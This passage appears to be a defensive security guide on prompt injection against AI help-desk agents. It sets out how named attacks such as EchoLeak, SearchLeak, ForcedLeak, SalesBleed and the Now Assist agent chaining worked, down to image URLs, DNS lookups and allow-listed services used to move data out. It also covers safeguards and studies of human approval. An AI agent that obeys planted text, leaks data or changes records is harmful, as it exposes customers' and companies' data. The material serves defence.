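To explain why models identify a speaker by how a passage sounds instead of by its label, Ye and colleagues measured how labels affect a model's internal activity. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to estimate from that activity which speaker the model attributes a passage to. The training data put the same passages of ordinary web text under each of five labels, so that the probes would learn only the effect of the labels. The researchers then gave the models text that sounded like a user but carried the label for tool output. If the models relied on the label, the probes' estimated probability of a user should have been close to 0%. In three of the models, it was between 79% and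 88%.

The label and the sound appear to affect the same internal signal. The degree of confusion, which the probes measured before the model began its answer, also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion and 70% where they measured the most.

Rahman and Kim (2026) reached a compatible conclusion in *The Framing Gap* from models' behaviour alone. Their agent summarised a web page while holding a dummy password that its instructions told it to keep secret. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the agent resisted ten kinds of plainly worded attack every time, but leaked the password in 32% of trials when the researchers reworded the planted request. When they removed the instruction to keep the password secret, the rate rose only to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the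 model had been weighing the planted text against that instruction, removing it should have made a larger difference. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model treated the text as part of the task.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are much better at many things. But Ye and colleagues doubt that good scores on injection tests show that the problem is solved. They argue that models resist mainly by recognising attacks like those in their training, which would explain why human testers in 2025 still successfully attacked models with near-perfect scores.

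A help desk is a particularly hard setting for this, because an honest customer's email also sounds like a person asking for something.

### Screening, marking and limiting the text

A service desk exists to process text from outsiders, so keeping that text away from the model is not a practical way to avoid the problem. A filter can't simply look for instructions, because most tickets contain some. For example, a supplier might ask the help desk to reset a password and confirm by email. The filter has to distinguish a request that staff should consider from one aimed at the assistant, and the two can use nearly the same words.

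Some agents have to read text that looks like an attack. Salesforce, for example, uses an agent to help sort the reports of security flaws that outsiders send in. A filter that rejected anything resembling an attack could reject valid reports.

**Classifiers.** A classifier is a separate program, often a small model, that scores text for signs of injection before the assistant reads it. The customer or platform vendor chooses the score at which to block. A stricter threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate tickets. Rahman and Kim tested a dedicated detector that caught all of their reworded attacks with no false alarms, which suggests that a model used only to detect injections catches them better than one that is also performing a task.

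That test was too small to rule out a substantial false-alarm rate. By the statistical method the paper uses elsewhere, zero false alarms in 130 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.9%. A rate of 2.9% would hold back 290 of every 10,000 honest tickets.

When attacks are rare, most of a classifier's alarms can be false. Suppose the fictional company receives 10,000 tickets from outsiders in a year, ten of them malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest tickets. It will flag about 100 honest tickets and nine or ten malicious ones, so more than nine in ten alarms will be false. The company can manage two alarms a week, but a platform with a thousand times as many tickets would need a department to review them. Missed attacks are the larger worry, since an attacker can keep trying.

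Attackers have evaded screening in deployed products. After Zenity reported its email attack, Microsoft's fix appeared to be mainly a classifier. Sharbat (2025) argues in *A Copilot Studio Story 2* that a classifier is not enough because people can phrase the same request in too many ways. ShareLeak shows that a system can also recognise an attack and still not stop it, so a customer should ask the vendor whether a flagged ticket still reaches the model.

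**Marking text by origin.** The harness can also put outsiders' text in a separate channel, and the model vendor can train the model to treat that channel as data. Rahman and Kim found that attacks still succeeded 38.8% of the time with separate channels and 32.5% of the time with SecAlign, a training method published in 2025. GPT-4o with neither defence leaked in 32% of trials in one run and 40% in another, so these figures are weak evidence that either defence helps. Given the findings about labels, this is unsurprising, at least for models that rely on how a passage sounds.

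Marks also get lost when text moves. When an employee saves a summary to the work notes, or a support email becomes a Jira ticket, the platform may show a colleague or a program as the author. A mark is useful only if it follows the text into every copy and summary. Even if the mark has no effect on the model, ordinary software can use it, for example to require supervised execution whenever a prompt contains an outsider's words.

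Stricter instructions to the model take even less effort, but their effect depends on the wording. Rahman and Kim eliminated leaks by forbidding disclosure "in any form". When they listed specific behaviours without that phrase, the leak rate was 48.8%.

**Limiting fields.** The customer can limit the text that the assistant reads. A menu or a field that accepts only digits gives an attacker almost no room to write instructions. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, the form field in ForcedLeak accepted up to 42,000 characters. That is about 7,000 words for what is normally a short enquiry, so a shorter limit would cause little inconvenience to people with honest enquiries. An assistant that only sorts tickets by department could perhaps work from the category and product menus without reading the description.

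A summary, however, needs the description, which is where the supplier writes. For such tasks, some planted text will eventually reach the model, whichever filter the company buys. Apart from the detector and the fragile instruction, two defences did best against Rahman and Kim's attacks. One restricted where the agent could send data, and the other kept the part that reads separate from the part that acts. Neither relied on recognising the attacks.

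## Finding and closing the ways data can leave

Deceiving an assistant is not enough to steal data. Suppose the planted text in the supplier's email deceives the fictional company's assistant, which searches old tickets for passwords and puts them in its summary. The summary appears on the help-desk employee's screen, but the supplier has no login and can't see it. The theft succeeds only if the passwords leave through an exit, meaning any route to somewhere the supplier can read them.

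Data usually leaves through the host platform, because the model only produces text and the surrounding software determines what happens to it. If an answer contains the web address of a picture, an interface that shows only plain text displays the address, and nothing leaves the company. An interface that shows pictures contacts the address, which can send data out, even though the model's output is the same. The platform's settings also determine whether an email goes out, who can read a comment and which other programs receive a copy. Data can also leave outside the platform, through the few tools that run on the model vendor's servers or through an employee who pastes a summary into an email.

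### Where data can get out

Images are the least obvious way for data to leave. A web page usually contains only the addresses of its pictures, and the browser fetches each picture from a server. An address can include extra text, which whoever runs the server can read. If a deceived model writes an image address that includes a customer's phone number, the browser sends the number to that server when it tries to load the picture. The employee sees at most a broken image. Zenity, whose researchers found several of the flaws in this field, traces the technique to Johann Rehberger's demonstration against Microsoft's Bing chatbot in June 2023. It still worked against a Salesforce product more than two years later.

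A link can carry data in the same way, but somebody has to click it.

Attackers need no such trick when the assistant can send email. In PipeLeak, the Agentforce flaw described above, the agent emailed the sales leads to the attacker, and Claw Times reports that the researchers found no limit on how much it would send. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that Microsoft 365 Copilot could not send email on its own when researchers attacked it in 2025. Those researchers had to find a much less direct way to get data out.

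Replies to a ticket's author are harder to restrict, because the author is supposed to receive them. The customer-service agent that Zenity copied from McKinsey's design answered whoever wrote to it. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* criticises McKinsey for letting any email trigger the original agent. An attacker doesn't have to give such an agent a destination for the data, because it already has the sender's address.

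Data can also leave without a message being sent. In Cato's demonstration against Atlassian's connector, the model wrote internal data into a ticket that the outsider could read. At the fictional company, suppliers can follow their tickets on a web page that shows the additional comments but not the work notes, so a supplier can read anything the assistant writes in the additional comments.

Connected applications can expose data from an otherwise harmless write. If the platform copies work notes to a contractor's system, or posts ticket updates in a chat channel that includes guests, outsiders may see text that the assistant wrote for colleagues. Some chat programs also fetch any linked page to show a preview, so posting a link there can have the same effect as displaying an image.

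An administrator can find the ways data can leave by reversing the method for finding entry points. For each place the assistant's output can appear, the administrator asks who can read it and which programs will process it next.

### Allow-lists, link redaction and browser policies

An allow-list is a list of trusted addresses, and the platform blocks connections to any other address. A list of forbidden addresses would be far weaker, because an attacker can register a new address in minutes. But an allow-list permits connections to every service at a listed address, including services that nobody considered when adding it, and it continues to permit them if the address changes owner.

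Link redaction software searches the model's answer for links and removes or disables those that lead outside. To be reliable, it has to recognise every way of writing a link and finish before the interface displays any of the answer.

A website can send a browser content policy, formally a Content Security Policy, with each page to tell the browser which addresses the page may load images and other material from. The browser enforces these rules even if redaction has missed something. However, the policy covers only the browser's own requests, so it does not stop a permitted server from contacting a forbidden one. A rule about images also does not stop an employee from clicking a link.

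Reddy and Gujral also recommend scanning the assistant's output for passwords and personal data. A scanner can recognise a card number by its format, but the value of a sales deal would be harder to detect because it looks like any other number.

### EchoLeak: one email and three failed safeguards

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal data by sending an employee an email. The employee did not have to open it, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The email mentioned an ordinary subject, such as leaves of absence. When the employee later asked Copilot about that subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material, followed the instructions hidden in it and sent out the most sensitive information it had at hand.

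Microsoft had safeguards against this, and Reddy and Gujral describe how each one failed. A classifier screened incoming text for injections but missed this one because the email read like a request to the human recipient and did not mention Copilot or AI.

Link redaction should then have removed the outside address from Copilot's answer. It detected links written in the most common format but missed another standard one, so the address stayed in the answer. A user would still have had to click the link, so the researchers had Copilot write the address as an image, which the browser would load automatically.

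The browser policy blocked images from unknown addresses, but its allow-list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside pages to preview them. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy permitted, and Teams then contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen data.

Layered safeguards give less protection than multiplying their miss rates suggests when an attacker can work on them one at a time. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, the usual calculation is that only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But once the researchers had an email that passed the classifier, they could keep it and start on the link filter. The safeguards made EchoLeak harder to build, but they did not make the finished attack as unreliable as the calculation implies.

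GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the American government's National Vulnerability Database. In both assessments, the attack was easy and required neither a login nor any action by the victim. Microsoft scored it higher because it judged that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component and include minor changes to data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw that month.

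Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection causing "concrete data exfiltration" from an AI system in real use. That seems too strong, since nobody is known to have used it to steal data outside the researchers' demonstration. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. It was new mainly because a single email could get past so many working safeguards.

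Reddy and Gujral also compare eight defences and predict that four would have stopped the final leak: an allow-list, a strict browser policy, a relay that fetches only images the company has approved, and human approval. They expect separating outsiders' text from the rest of the prompt to fail, although elsewhere they write that it could have blocked the attack. They ran no experiments, so these are informed guesses. Still, the first three defences directly restrict how data can leave, and human approval can too if a person reviews what goes out.

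### SearchLeak: the same product a year later

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed another way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, through its enterprise search page. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the three flaws the attack needed.

A link to the search page could contain a question, and Copilot would act on it as soon as the page opened, as if the employee had typed it. An attacker could therefore give Copilot instructions by getting an employee to click a link. Copilot then searched everything the employee could open, including emails, which often contain security codes. The attacker did not have to plant text in a record, so a list of fields that outsiders can write in would not have included this entry point.

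Microsoft had a safeguard against images in Copilot's answers, which converted each finished answer into plain text. But the browser displayed the answer piece by piece as Copilot wrote it, so the browser requested the image before the conversion happened.

The browser policy again stopped the image from loading directly from the attacker's server. But it allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing's image search would fetch a picture from any address it was given. Bing's server, where the browser policy did not apply, then made the request to the attacker's server.

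Apart from the injected question, these were ordinary web flaws. Varonis writes that engineers have known for more than a decade about servers that can be made to fetch an attacker's address. A more robust model might have refused to put an email's title into an image address, but the instruction looked like the employee's own request. Cleaning the answer before displaying it would have stopped this attack with any model.

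The Bing route closely resembles the Teams route in EchoLeak. After that earlier flaw, Microsoft either did not check its allow-list for similar services, checked but missed Bing, or accepted the risk. Varonis advises security teams to treat any trusted address that fetches pages on request as a possible way for data to leave. It also advises employees to inspect links before clicking. That would have helped less here, because the link led to a real Microsoft site and only its unusual length might have raised suspicion.

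Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but scored it at 6.5, and the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' report on the flaw (2026). The need for a click presumably lowered the scores, but it offers little protection to a company whose employees click links all day.

According to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), Varonis soon found another Copilot flaw that let attackers steal data through a crafted link, and Microsoft patched it in August 2026. The ReLeak attacks followed in December.

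### ForcedLeak and SalesBleed: one form, two exits

In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a similar vulnerability in Salesforce's Agentforce. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* lists its severity as 9.4 out of 10. An outsider could plant text through the public form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked an agent about the resulting lead, the agent would collect data about other leads and put it in the address of an image. The data at risk included contact details, internal communications and sales plans, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

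Salesforce's browser policy allowed images only from a list of trusted addresses. One of these had expired, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that anyone could buy it for as little as $5. The browser checked only whether an address was on the list, so it would allow images from this one even if a stranger now owned it.

Salesforce took back control of the expired address, so attackers could no longer use it to collect data. It also began enforcing a list called Trusted URLs, which stopped agents from sending output to web addresses outside the list (Martin, 2025, *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*). The list was the more valuable change because it also blocked many addresses that no researcher had yet tried. But strangers could still submit text through the form, and agents could still read it and follow instructions in it, with the same access to customer records.

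A list of web addresses does not control email, either, so it did not stop PipeLeak the following spring.

In September 2026 Zenity disclosed SalesBleed, which again began with the public form for sales enquiries. This time Salesforce redacted links to addresses outside its Trusted URLs list to stop such leaks. Poireault reports that the attack evaded the redaction by using the domain name system (DNS), which computers consult to find the server behind a web address. A lookup can reach a server run by the address's owner, so it can carry data out even if nobody visits the site.

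Salesforce fixed the redaction, which stopped the attack. But the agent could still read strangers' text, display links or images, and access sensitive records, a combination that Zenity considers the real problem. Zenity's demonstration took company names and deal sizes, but Zenity says it could have taken anything the agent's search tool could reach. If the agent had been able to search only the lead in question, the same redaction failure would have exposed very little.

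In one year, researchers got data out of Agentforce through an expired web domain, email and DNS, and each attack started with a lead form open to the public. Salesforce was right to close these routes, but customers can't conclude from the latest fix that there are no others.

### Is closing the exits enough?

There is good reason to concentrate on closing the ways data can leave. If all of them are closed, an outsider learns nothing even when planted text deceives the assistant. The blocks still work after the vendor replaces the model, and they do not depend on recognising an attack, which the classifier in EchoLeak failed to do. Limiting where the agent could send data was also one of the most effective defences in Rahman and Kim's experiments.

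The fictional company could try to reach that point. Its list of exits might look like this:

| Exit | Control | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the assistant's answers | Load images only from the company's own platform | Pictures from suppliers' websites do not appear |
| Links in the assistant's answers | Make only links to the platform's own records clickable | Employees have to copy other addresses by hand |
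| Email to new addresses | Send only to contacts that an employee has added | A new supplier waits until someone adds them |
| Replies to the ticket's author | Use standard replies, filled in only from that ticket | Replies are stiff, and unusual questions wait for a person |
| Comments that the supplier can read | Let the assistant write only in the work notes | An employee has to copy useful answers into the comments |
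| Connected applications | Stop copying the assistant's text to other systems | Contractors and programmers miss some updates |
| Outside requests by the vendor's servers | Ask the platform vendor to restrict them | Little, but the company depends on the vendor's answer |

The controls on images and links remove little that a help desk needs. It can manage without images from unfamiliar websites, and most links in a summary lead to other tickets anyway. A company could reasonably apply both controls before switching the assistant on.

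The control on email to new addresses is also fairly easy to add, but it protects less than it seems to. If the attacker has posed as a supplier for long enough, an employee may already have added them as a contact. An allow-list limits who can receive messages but not what each recipient can be sent, so the company would also need to limit the contents of the email, or at least how many records one message can include.

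Replies are the hardest part to secure, because answering people is much of a help desk's job. Limiting the assistant to standard replies would prevent most theft. If the platform fills in the ticket number and status itself, the model can choose the wrong reply but cannot add a password to it. However, a company that bought the assistant to answer suppliers' varied questions would lose much of what it paid for. If the company allows free-form replies instead, data can still leave through them, so it has to limit what the assistant can read while writing them.

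Customers cannot control the item in the last row. In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, Microsoft's own services passed the data on, and no customer could have removed Teams or Bing from Copilot's allow-list. Customers can ask the vendor which trusted services fetch outside addresses and who checks that the company still owns every address on the allow-list. If the vendor cannot answer these questions, it has probably not looked into them.

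If the company were 95% sure that it had closed each of the seven exits, and any mistakes were independent, there would still be about a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) that at least one was open, and an attacker needs only one. This calculation leaves out any exits that the administrator did not think to list, which might well have included DNS before SalesBleed.

A company should therefore close the routes by which data can leave and limit what the assistant can read. Closing routes makes theft less likely, and limiting access reduces what an attacker gets if a route is still open. Closing a route should take priority when it has little downside, as with images. When the product exists to provide that route, limiting access will usually protect more data for the same inconvenience to users.

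Finding and closing the ways data can leave does not prevent harmful changes to it. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel-booking agent that researchers got to leak data and to change the price of a trip to $0. The price change did its damage as soon as the agent updated the booking, without any data having to leave. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributes such problems partly to overly broad permissions.

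Zenity reported a similar weakness in Einstein, an earlier Salesforce assistant. Text planted through public support forms could lead Einstein to corrupt records. At the fictional company, an assistant with no way to send data out could still mark hundreds of urgent tickets as resolved, and the employees who filed them would wait for help and not get it.

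## Deciding which actions need approval and which agents may call each other

Requiring an assistant to ask someone first can stop it from wrongly marking hundreds of urgent tickets as resolved, but only if that person reads the request before approving it. The company also has to know which actions the assistant can trigger. These can go well beyond its own tools, because some platforms let one agent pass a task to another.

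### How a task passes from agent to agent

ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide* shows that the same kinds of event can start an agent as an ordinary workflow, such as a change to a record. According to ServiceNow's *Create an AI agent*, an email can trigger an agent directly only if it is a reply, but a stranger's first email can still trigger one indirectly by creating a ticket.

Suppose a supplier's email becomes a ticket at the fictional company, and the ticket triggers an agent that sorts and summarises it. The supplier has also asked for a correction to an invoice. This agent has no tool for that, so it calls the orchestrator, the software that coordinates the agents, for help. The orchestrator picks the agent that seems most suitable, and that agent corrects the invoice record. That change can trigger another workflow, whose agent uses a connector to report a fault in the programmers'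 software.

ServiceNow's *Understand AI agents* presents chaining agents that each do one job as a way to complete complex work. The chain can also include other companies' agents. In ServiceNow, activating an outside agent makes it discoverable, and a separate switch lets other platforms call a ServiceNow agent. An administrator who wants to know where a task can go has to check both settings.

Suppose the summarising agent can only read tickets, a second agent can create and update records, and a third can send email. If the first can call the other two, an attacker who deceives it with planted text may be able to read tickets, create and update records, and send email. In general, when an agent is deceived, the tools at risk are its own and those of every agent the task can reach through any number of handovers. The weakest agent may therefore be as powerful as the strongest one it can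 call, and it is often the easiest to attack, because companies give jobs like reading strangers' text to agents with few tools.

This is an upper limit, because any agent along the way might ignore the planted request or fail to pass it on. Permissions still apply, although one agent with a broad service account can extend the whole chain's access.

ServiceNow limits chains that loop. It says that, by default, its platform stops new runs once an agent has updated the same record for the same purpose five times in 15 minutes. An attack may need only one update, so it could succeed before the limit applies.

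### Three defaults in Now Assist

In November 2025, AppOmni disclosed that an attacker could exploit these handovers in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product, through second-order prompt injection. The attacker plants text that tricks one agent into getting a more powerful agent to act.

Costello, who also found BodySnatcher, used two agents that came with the product. One categorised and summarised tickets, and the other could read, create and update them. Only an administrator could use the channel where they ran. Costello created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's and, as that user, filed a ticket containing planted text. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, it called the second, which copied the contents of a ticket the user could not read into the user's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

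Three default settings made this possible. The platform's language model supported agent discovery, which lets agents find each other. Agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team. The platform also marked each published agent as discoverable. Switching models would not have helped, because both models available at the time supported discovery.

The agents ran with the administrator's permissions, so the access rules allowed each step. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email data out of the company. AppOmni does not report how many attempts failed, so the tests show that the protection can miss an attack but not how often it does.

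### Is an unsafe default a flaw?

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents had behaved as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default settings.

ServiceNow has a reasonable case. Agents' ability to find each other is a selling point, and customers who don't want this can change the settings. The agents did only what the administrator had permission to do.

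But customers set access rules to keep certain people from reading certain records, and here someone read a record that the rules barred them from reading. The software can follow its specification at every step and still fail at that purpose, much as Tymshare's compiler did. The customer may not have chosen this outcome, either. AppOmni writes that the platform groups agents into teams "often without users realizing it", and an administrator could find each of the three defaults sensible without considering them together.

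Some platforms have safer defaults. HappyFox, which sells ticketing software, starts new agents in supervised mode. Salesforce reportedly made human confirmation the default for agents' emails after PipeLeak. Even ServiceNow's developer guide lists supervision as the default for workflows that combine several agents, although customers can set individual tools to run unsupervised.

A default is best treated as a flaw if a customer who follows the normal setup ends up with access rules that a low-privileged user can get around. By that test, Now Assist had a flawed default. The label matters to customers because a recognised flaw usually gets a patch and an entry in the public catalogue, which security teams monitor. Intended behaviour may get only a new paragraph in the documentation, which is easy to miss after installation. A customer who keeps every system patched could still have all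 three settings switched on, so someone has to check them by hand.

### Limiting what a chain of agents can do

AppOmni recommends separate teams, each containing only the agents that a particular task needs. Ten agents in one team have 90 possible direct handovers (10 × 9), while ten agents in five teams of two have only ten. The most important separation is between agents that read strangers' text and agents that can change or send things. Separate teams do not prevent the deception, as AppOmni acknowledges, but they limit the damage to what one team's tools can do. However, an agent cannot get help from outside its team, so an employee will need to pass on some requests.

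ServiceNow's rules on who may invoke each agent would not have stopped Costello's attack, because the person who triggered the agents was an administrator authorized to use them.

Supervised execution would at least have given the administrator a chance to notice the attack. ServiceNow customers choose whether to use it for each tool. AppOmni recommends it for every tool that changes records or sends email, and says its attacks succeeded only when tools ran fully autonomously. A system-wide setting, off by default, overrides the supervision of individual tools, so administrators should also check that setting.

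Atlassian bases the choice between autonomous and supervised work on the type of request. Its *Execution modes in Request Resolver* recommends autonomous work for routine requests, such as access to an application, and rules it out for onboarding new employees. In supervised mode, an employee approves a plan for the whole request. In either mode, the agent pauses at steps it has "low confidence" in executing, which can include irreversible ones such as deleting files or sending external emails. If the model estimates that confidence itself, planted text might raise it, so a fixed list of actions that always require a pause would be safer.

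**Who may create or edit an agent.** Someone who can edit an agent may be able to give it new tools or turn off its supervision, so permission to edit can give as much power as permission to use the most powerful tool available. ServiceNow requires a special administrator role to create agents. Two reports from July 2026 show why this permission needs close control.

The first flaw was in Dialogflow CX, Google's software for building chatbots. According to The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026), an attacker needed permission to edit one agent and could then have taken over others in the same project that also used custom code. The attacker could have read live conversations and made the bots ask people for their passwords. The second flaw, in ChatGPT's workspace agents, required only that an employee click a link. Zenity's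 *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes how the click created a new agent that had the employee's access, followed an attacker's instructions and ran with approvals switched off. OpenAI has fixed this flaw.

Restricting who may build agents would probably have reduced the number of employees whose account or careless click was enough for an attack, but it would not have fixed either product.

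**Retiring unused agents.** An unused agent may still be discoverable, in which case other agents in its team can call it. Retiring it removes its tools from every chain that could reach it, with little disruption to anyone. Automatic shutdown is not a substitute, because ServiceNow can detect agents that run out of control but by default only warns about them. The warning also requires repeated runs on at least 25 records, whereas Costello's attack involved two tickets.

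### Do people check what they approve?

People who are asked to approve an agent's actions often fail to stop dangerous ones, judging by several studies from 2026. The largest is from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before running many commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show whether users would reject a dangerous one. To test that, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

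An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were coders working on a project that was not their own, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated check. A help-desk employee who knows the supplier might do better. But the decline over a session is a bad sign for any plan to have staff approve hundreds of actions a day. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

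Better information helps people decide which of an agent's requests to approve. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Many were unsafe only because of earlier steps. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but an earlier step put raw invoice data in the file.

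| What the approval request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

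Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a study where half the requests were unsafe. Real attacks are much rarer, so employees will probably be less alert.

One approval can also allow several actions. ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action* gives an example workflow that pauses for an employee to review what an agent has written about an incident, then continues and can send email notifications. An employee who thinks they are only checking a note may also be approving an email.

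People also find it hard to commit themselves in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these unrequested actions. Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" 81% of the time. When the agent then asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, so the approval rate is not purely a measure of carelessness. But a company that wants to rule out an action should block it in a setting rather than leave the decision to whoever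 is asked.

Frequent approval requests also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). An "always allow" button reduces fatigue but silently widens what the agent may do, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

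Microsoft suggests reviewing an IT operations agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then letting it act alone wherever staff consistently approve. This is mostly sensible, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A company following Microsoft's advice could permanently allow actions that its staff had approved carelessly. It should check a sample of the approved actions before letting the agent take any of them alone.

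Safety also depends on who approves an action. HappyFox lets anyone who can reply to a ticket approve an agent's changes to it. This is convenient, but some of those people may not be able to judge the changes. Approval provides no protection if the platform has not authenticated the approver.

### Ten actions at the fictional company

If the assistant takes 300 actions a day and each approval takes 33 seconds, as in the best design that Hossain and colleagues tested, approving all of them would take two and three-quarter hours, while approving 20 would take 11 minutes. The company therefore has to reserve approval for the few actions where an employee's judgement adds something.

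*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. The platform first blocks whatever is forbidden, then allows whatever is low-risk, and sends the rest to a person. Applied to the help desk, that might give the following rules:

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the open ticket for an employee | Automatic | It changes no record, and only the employee sees the result |
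| Choose a ticket's category | Automatic | The value comes from a menu, and staff can easily correct it |
| Add to the work notes, under the assistant's name | Automatic | Suppliers cannot read them, and staff can see who wrote the text |
| Send a standard acknowledgement | Automatic | The platform fills in the ticket number, so the model cannot add data |
| Reply to a supplier in its own words | Approved | Nobody can reliably recall an email, and it could contain someone else's data |
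| Mark a ticket as resolved | Approved | Staff can reopen it, but the person who filed it may be left waiting for help |
| Report a fault in the programmers' software | Approved | The text moves to a system with different readers and perhaps other agents |
| Copy text from one person's ticket into another's | Forbidden | It can get around access rules, and staff can link the tickets instead |
| Change a personnel file or an account's roles | Forbidden | The help desk's assistant does not need to, and a mistake could be very costly |
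| Create or edit an agent | Forbidden | A new or altered agent could escape all the other rules |

The rule on resolving tickets is the most debatable. If the assistant resolves 200 simple tickets a day, staff will soon approve them without looking. The company could instead let it resolve a limited number automatically and ask the people who filed them whether the problem is fixed. The approval screen for replies should show which records the text came from, because a polite and accurate email can still contain another supplier's prices.

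The administrator should remove the tools that perform forbidden actions, both from the assistant and from every agent it can call, because an instruction to the model is not enough to prevent those actions. If the assistant cannot change a personnel file but can pass the task to an HR agent that can, the file can still be changed.

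## Designing the platform so that a deceived model can do little harm

Removing a tool prevents its misuse whatever the model decides. Some researchers want to build whole agents on that principle, assuming that some prompt injections will succeed and designing the agent to limit the harm. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose as a general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current kinds of language model.

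### A customer's email in the MATRA study

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much such limits can achieve. It presents a method for rating the risks of a particular agent and applies it to a software developer's use of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The developer runs a booking website and uses the agent to answer customers' emails. The agent can also query the website's database. In one scenario, a malicious customer hides instructions in an email attachment in an attempt to steal other customers' personal data.

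The theft requires the customer to deceive the agent and then get the data out. For each of these, MATRA rates the easiest route open to the attacker. The likelihood of the theft is the lower of the two ratings:

likelihood of theft = min(easiest way to deceive the agent, easiest way to get data out)

With OpenClaw's default settings, both ratings were High. Since a leak would also do serious damage, the overall risk was 9, the top of the scale. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access left the risk at 9, because the agent could still email the data or put it in an image address. The risk fell to 3 when the researchers added a list of permitted email recipients and a filter that removed suspicious web addresses from the agent's messages. The chance of deceiving the agent stayed High throughout, because its job is to read customers' emails.

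These ratings are expert judgements on a three-point scale, not measurements of real attacks. The lower risk also looks optimistic, because the attacker is a customer, and a list that permits every customer would still let the agent send the attacker another customer's booking.

Another scenario in the study has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, and the agent writes a database command that cancels the paid ones too. Giving the agent a read-only database login lowers this risk from 6 to 3.

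### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Separating reading from acting was one of the most effective defences in Rahman and Kim's experiments. In 2023, Willison proposed a version that uses two models. A planner takes the employee's request and chooses the tools, but never receives text from outsiders. A reader processes that text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the reader's answer in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. When the planner uses the variable in a tool call, the software fills in the value.

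Planted text then cannot determine the agent's actions, but it can still corrupt the values those actions use. If the reader has to find a colleague's email address in a message, planted text could make it return the attacker's address, and the planner would send the email there without seeing the address.

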